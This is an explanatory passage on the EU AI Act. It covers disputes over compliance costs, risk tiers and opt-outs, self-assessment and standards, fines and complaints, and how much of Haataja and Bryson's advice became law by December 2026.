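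None of the cost figures includes benefits. The Commission said Mueller had ignored the value of legal certainty and public trust, and he replied that there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding back European start-ups. Bryson believes that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, having a single set of rules for the whole market has been worth far more to companies, even small ones, than compliance has cost them, but she says the research behind this has not yet been peer reviewed.

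### Interests and recollections

Haataja's company, Saidot, stood to gain if the Act passed and small firms bought compliance software. The Center for Data Innovation belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) linked the Center to large technology companies through its board members. CEPS was defending work the Commission had paid for, and the Commission was defending its own proposal. All of them relied on the same study, so readers can check the arithmetic regardless of the motives.

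Bryson's later account of the dispute doesn't match the published figures. In 2025, she recalled that an American think tank, which she didn't name, had claimed "more like two million euro per company per year", and that Haataja had put the cost at something between €80,000 and €200,000, depending on the company.

The 2021 preprint responds to the Center for Data Innovation, so this is almost certainly the think tank she meant. But the Center's figure for a small business was €400,000, a fifth of what she remembered, and most of that was not an annual cost. The figure she attributed to Haataja is also far above the 2022 summary's maximum of €14,500 for a provider.

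She may have been thinking of the study's figures for quality management. Renda and colleagues put the basic set-up of a new system, before audits and other extras, at €80,000 to €160,000. If she was, the two sides were much closer than her story suggests, with top figures of €200,000 and €400,000. Bryson concludes that the true cost is "a lot closer to zero than to two million", which is right, but the same is true of Mueller's figure.

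### Costs in practice

Nobody has yet had to pay the full cost of high-risk compliance. The deadlines have moved back by up to two years, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). Any money companies have spent so far has gone on preparation.

The rules for general-purpose models already apply. Before their text was final, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the Parliament's proposed version would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the capital needed to build a model. The assumptions were cautious: five full-time staff for three months on San Francisco salaries, and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one. The share is small largely because these models are so expensive to build.

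The better recent evidence on companies' experience comes from interviews. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), published in full by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, start-ups, associations and civil society groups. The researchers concluded that companies struggled less with the AI Act itself than with its overlap with other EU rules, especially those on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Smaller firms often found it hard to tell which rules applied to a particular use and how to show that they complied with several sets at once.

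Fifteen interviews can't establish an average cost, but they reveal a weakness in the 2021 figures. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of the tasks a company would carry out once it knew what the law required, but left out the legal advice it might need to find that out. The Commission expected compliance to be easiest for manufacturers under existing product law, because they already had quality management systems. But manufacturers of medical devices and machinery now have to reconcile the AI Act with those older rules.

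## Risk tiers, conformity assessment and enforcement

A company's duties under the AI Act depend first on which of four risk levels its product falls into. In 2022, Haataja and Bryson called this scheme "simple and actionable", because a provider can look up a use on a list and see what it has to do. They thought the list of high-risk uses would be hard to challenge, since the Commission had drawn it from proposals by the Parliament, standards bodies, its own experts and public consultations. In their experience, organisations working in the listed fields rarely disputed it. The list is in an annex, so the Commission can update it without reopening the whole law.

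### Fixed levels or a sliding scale

In the same article, Haataja and Bryson also called for finer gradations of risk. A fixed level depends on what a system is for, not how many people it affects, so a start-up's duties stay the same even if its product comes to affect 40 million people. They wanted to treat the levels as minimums, with some adjustment for scale. A company that thought its product was riskier than its label could voluntarily take on some of the next level's duties. If the authorities later reclassified the product, perhaps after a public incident, the company could use that work to show it had taken care.

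In the volume by Raue and colleagues, Bryson names the fixed risk levels as the one point on which legislators did not follow their advice. She had heard the law professor Karen Yeung tell the Council of Europe that diligence should match a company's own assessment of the risk, and she agreed. Bryson concedes that software companies seem to prefer fixed levels because they want certainty, though she suspects that some hope to count as low-risk and avoid regulation altogether. Fixed levels also give supervisors the certainty they need, since it is much easier to show that a recruitment tool lacks a required document than that its maker should have rated the risk higher.

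In 2023 the Parliament proposed an amendment that sounds similar to Yeung's idea, and Haataja and Bryson rejected it. Under the amendment, a listed use would count as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk of harm". A provider that thought its system posed no such risk could send the authority a one-page letter and start selling, and the authority would have three months to object.

Haataja and Bryson found this "extremely problematic". They argued that it cast doubt on a list that was based on evidence of harm, gave reluctant companies room for self-serving interpretations, and would require authorities to hire many more staff to read the letters. They feared that the Act would end up being used against a few hand-picked companies after something had gone wrong.

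Their two positions are compatible if the levels are minimums, because a company's own judgement can then add duties but seldom remove them. Bryson's 2025 account of Yeung's proposal leaves out the minimum. Without it, a provider that sets its own level of diligence has the same reason to understate the risk as a provider that writes the letter.

Article 6(3) of the adopted Act keeps an opt-out but narrows it. A listed system escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and does one of four things:

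- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. Software that converts CVs to a standard format could therefore be exempt from the high-risk tier, but software that scores job or loan applicants could not, which protects the people Bryson was most worried about.

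The procedure is looser than the one she and Haataja criticized. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the provider to document its reasoning and register the system, but not to notify an authority that could object. This spares the authorities many notifications, but a wrong classification may go unnoticed. A provider might also split one hiring product into several "preparatory" parts. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the Commission's draft guidelines are meant to prevent this by having such parts assessed as a whole, but don't explain where one system ends and another begins.

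In 2022, Haataja and Bryson objected to the top risk tier's exceptions for police use of live face recognition in public places. One exception covered searches for missing children. They thought it would let police carry on as usual, because kidnappings happen daily, mostly in custody disputes. They told the Commission to "make up its mind" whether to ban the practice or regulate it.

By 2025 Bryson was more relaxed about the exceptions, comparing them to a passport gate on the grounds that the cameras are used to find particular people, not to track everyone. The comparison is weak because a passport gate checks one traveller against one photograph, while a street camera has to scan every passer-by to find a particular person. Bryson also sees a danger that hackers or a future government could take over the cameras.

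Bryson believes big companies forced the rules for general-purpose models into the Act, most likely to make generative AI too expensive for smaller rivals. She accepts the result because the heavy costs fall only on the largest developers, who she thinks deserve them.

### Duties that apply only to AI

The Parliament also wanted organisations to assess the effect of high-risk AI on fundamental rights before using it. A firm using recruitment software would have had to do this assessment, seek the views of affected groups, notify the authority and reach an agreement with workers' representatives. The Act would have placed none of these duties on a firm that sifted applications by hand.

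Haataja and Bryson thought this made no sense, because a hiring decision changes someone's life whether or not a computer is involved. Machine learning by default picks up the biases of the people who would otherwise do the work, and a well-designed system may provide better explanations of its decisions than an overworked recruiter. They had also heard that some personnel departments used AI to find good candidates they had previously overlooked, though nobody would say so on the record. They favoured consulting workers, but under general labour law, as in Germany.

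There is one good reason to treat software differently. A prejudiced recruiter affects only one employer's applicants, but hundreds of employers may buy the same program, which could then reject the same person at all of them. This mainly supports duties on the provider, which can test the program once for everyone, and only partly justifies a separate assessment by every employer.

Haataja and Bryson opposed the new environmental and accessibility duties on the same grounds as the hiring assessments. The final law is somewhat closer to their position. Article 27 requires a fundamental-rights assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. In 2025 Bryson had the impression that the hiring assessments were still in the law, but most private employers don't have to carry one out. They only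 have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The duty to document energy use now falls mainly on providers of general-purpose models.

### Who checks a high-risk system

The provider of recruitment software carries out its own conformity assessment. It checks whether its quality management system, technical documentation and plan for monitoring the product after sale meet the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

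Outside audits are the exception. A notified body, usually a private certification firm that the provider chooses and pays, must assess some biometric systems if the provider has not followed harmonised standards. It also assesses AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices.

Haataja and Bryson supported self-assessment as a way to keep the burden proportionate, and expected harmonised standards to improve its quality. Standards committees draw on more kinds of expertise than one company's AI team and follow an established method. If a standard proves inadequate, the Commission can write its own specifications. Authorities that monitor the market should also notice if products that follow a standard keep breaking the law.

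They did see a danger of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. They proposed treating certification as voluntary evidence of due diligence. A small firm could then show in other ways that it had taken care, and a large firm couldn't rely on a certificate alone.

The Act partly works like this, because providers don't have to follow harmonised standards. But those that do get a legal presumption in their favour, which is stronger than evidence of care. A provider that ignores the standards must work out what the law's general terms require and defend its reading. Following the standards will be cheaper and safer for most companies, so the people who write them largely decide what the law means in practice.

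Those people work through CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. This is a reasonable way to decide how strong a trampoline should be, but a standard on bias might have to specify how much more often a system may wrongly reject women than men, which is a political question. Consumer groups often lack the money and expertise to take part, and the Parliament cannot veto the result. Haataja and Bryson relied on the "wide representation" typical of standards work but also, more convincingly, asked the Commission to check whether affected communities had enough of a say.

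David Restrepo Amariles and Aurore Troussel, also in the volume by Raue and colleagues, describe the Act as "meta-regulation", in which the state requires companies to set up their own internal controls and then supervises those controls. This approach draws on the companies' expertise and saves public money. It also depends on their cooperation and leaves them to judge risks to other people's rights, which some will do badly or dishonestly. Regulators that leave the detailed work to companies may also never learn enough to challenge them.

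They also compare the Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Most providers of high-risk AI face no such audit, so authorities have to find bad assessments themselves.

Haataja and Bryson guarded against dishonesty by basing the documentation on the system's own code, data and development history. They didn't want developers to "Volkswagen" it, a reference to the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner in official tests than on the road. Such records make a false account harder to sustain, but they help less when a company honestly misjudges how its product will affect people.

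### Data "free of bias"

In 2022, Haataja and Bryson objected to the draft's requirement that datasets be "free of bias", which they thought no company could meet. They warned that it would invite ridicule and frivolous lawsuits. All data reflect an imperfect world, and Bryson later added that data without any bias would be noise. In 2025, she recalled suspecting that some corporation had suggested the wording to make the Act unenforceable, but she gave no evidence for this.

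Article 10 of the draft AI Act required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and separately required providers to examine the data for possible biases. A recital softened the first requirement, under which data should meet the standard "sufficiently" in view of the system's purpose.

Their criticism still applies to the actual wording, because no large dataset is complete or free of errors. The draft also put breaches of the data rules in the same top bracket of fines as prohibited practices, at up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The final law requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible", and caps the fine at 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

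### Fines, regulators and complaints

Fines on public authorities mattered to Haataja and Bryson because many of the most dangerous uses of AI are in policing, border control and welfare. The draft let each member state decide whether to fine its own authorities, which they called "simply unacceptable". A private supplier could be fined heavily for a faulty system while the agency using it paid nothing, which would give the agency less reason to supervise the system properly.

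The final law did not fix this. Article 99(8) still lets member states decide how far to fine public authorities, so an agency may be fined in one country but not in another for the same breach. Public authorities also have until August 2030 to make many of their existing systems comply.

Haataja and Bryson had more success with their request for independent regulators. The Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, although a government can still assign this role to an agency that answers to a ministry.

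Independent regulators can do little without staff. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected enforcement to need 1 to 25 extra full-time employees per member state, which looks very low for a law that covers both police software and medical devices. In *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, Bryson wrote that finding the will and the money to enforce the EU's digital laws would be a continuing challenge.

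Bryson returned to weak enforcement in 2025, calling it "a big problem with GDPR". Her example of slow enforcement, the Irish Apple tax case, fits less well because it concerned state aid rather than data protection. She also worried about who was joining the Commission's oversight bodies, because she saw no sign of the worldwide search for talent that she thought such a prominent law deserved. She understood the wish for local expertise, and she based her doubts on an impression rather than a study of appointments.

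Complaints from the public can partly make up for a lack of inspectors, and Haataja and Bryson changed their minds about whether individuals should have a right to complain. In 2022, they defended the draft's failure to include one, arguing that ordinary people lack the information and technical skill to judge whether a system meets the requirements. They argued that monitoring should be left to providers, deployers and authorities, and suggested feedback channels for everyone else.

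A year later they welcomed the Parliament's proposed right to complain as "long awaited by many (including us)", without mentioning their earlier view. The later position is better because a rejected applicant doesn't need to prove that a system breaks the law, only to give an authority a reason to investigate. Complaints by individuals have also led to some of the most important court rulings under European data protection law.

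Article 85 of the final Act lets any person or organisation complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account. The Act omits the Parliament's proposed right to take an inactive authority to court. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

The public database of high-risk systems could make complaints easier to write. Haataja and Bryson called it a "well-hidden, golden secret" of the draft, because journalists and researchers could use it to connect an incident with similar products elsewhere. They wanted other providers to be able to register voluntarily, and wanted courts to count registration in a provider's favour if something later went wrong. The adopted database has a serious gap, however, because the public cannot see entries for police, migration and border systems.

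### How much of their advice became law

Bryson's claim that legislators took up almost all of the 2022 recommendations was about the Parliament's draft, and the adopted law supports a more modest claim.

| Request in 2022 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|
| State that all software is a product | No; the revised Product Liability Directive does so for liability |
| Define AI by its applications | Partly; the list of techniques has gone, but a system must still "infer" |
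| Link the Act to data protection law | Largely; providers must declare that systems using personal data comply with the GDPR |
| Fine public authorities and make regulators independent | Member states decide on fines; regulators must act independently |
| Settle the exceptions for face recognition | No; exceptions remain |
| Make the data requirements realistic | Yes |
| Fit the duties to a small firm's size and reach | Partly; simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, but no adjustment for the number of people affected |
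| Involve affected people | Partly; civil society sits on an advisory forum, but providers need not consult those affected |

Only the request on data was clearly met in full. The most important request that failed was for fines on public authorities, because Haataja and Bryson had thought the Act's credibility depended on such fines.

### The law in December 2026

The Act's enforcement framework took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, can now demand information, evaluate models and require changes, and the Commission can fine providers of these models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

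The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI began on the same day. Haataja and Bryson praised it in 2022 because people receive the information while using the system, rather than in a privacy policy they never read. A related duty to mark AI-generated content is proving harder to meet. Slaughter and May report that plain text is especially difficult to mark, because some methods alter the wording and editing can remove the mark.

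The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A rejected applicant can complain to an authority now, but most of the duties that would help them do not apply yet.

Late standards were a main reason for the delay. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for delivering them. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also still in draft in September 2026. Haataja and Bryson wrote in 2022 that companies should not use missing standards as an excuse for poor documentation, and should gradually adopt the required practices in the meantime. Bryson's chapter appeared in August 2025, before the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

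The revised Product Liability Directive also changes the law on compensation, for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. As Bryson points out, it covers even systems that avoid the high-risk label. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, so it would help someone injured by a faulty medical device. But its recitals exclude claims based only on discrimination or financial loss, such as those from being wrongly refused a loan.

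A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped a person wrongly refused a loan. Tristan Radtke writes in the volume by Raue and colleagues that the draft covered more kinds of damage, let claimants obtain evidence and in some cases presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. In 2023, Haataja and Bryson had counted on it to provide a fair remedy for people harmed by AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October. Someone wrongly refused a loan must therefore rely on data protection law, anti-discrimination law and national rules on compensation.
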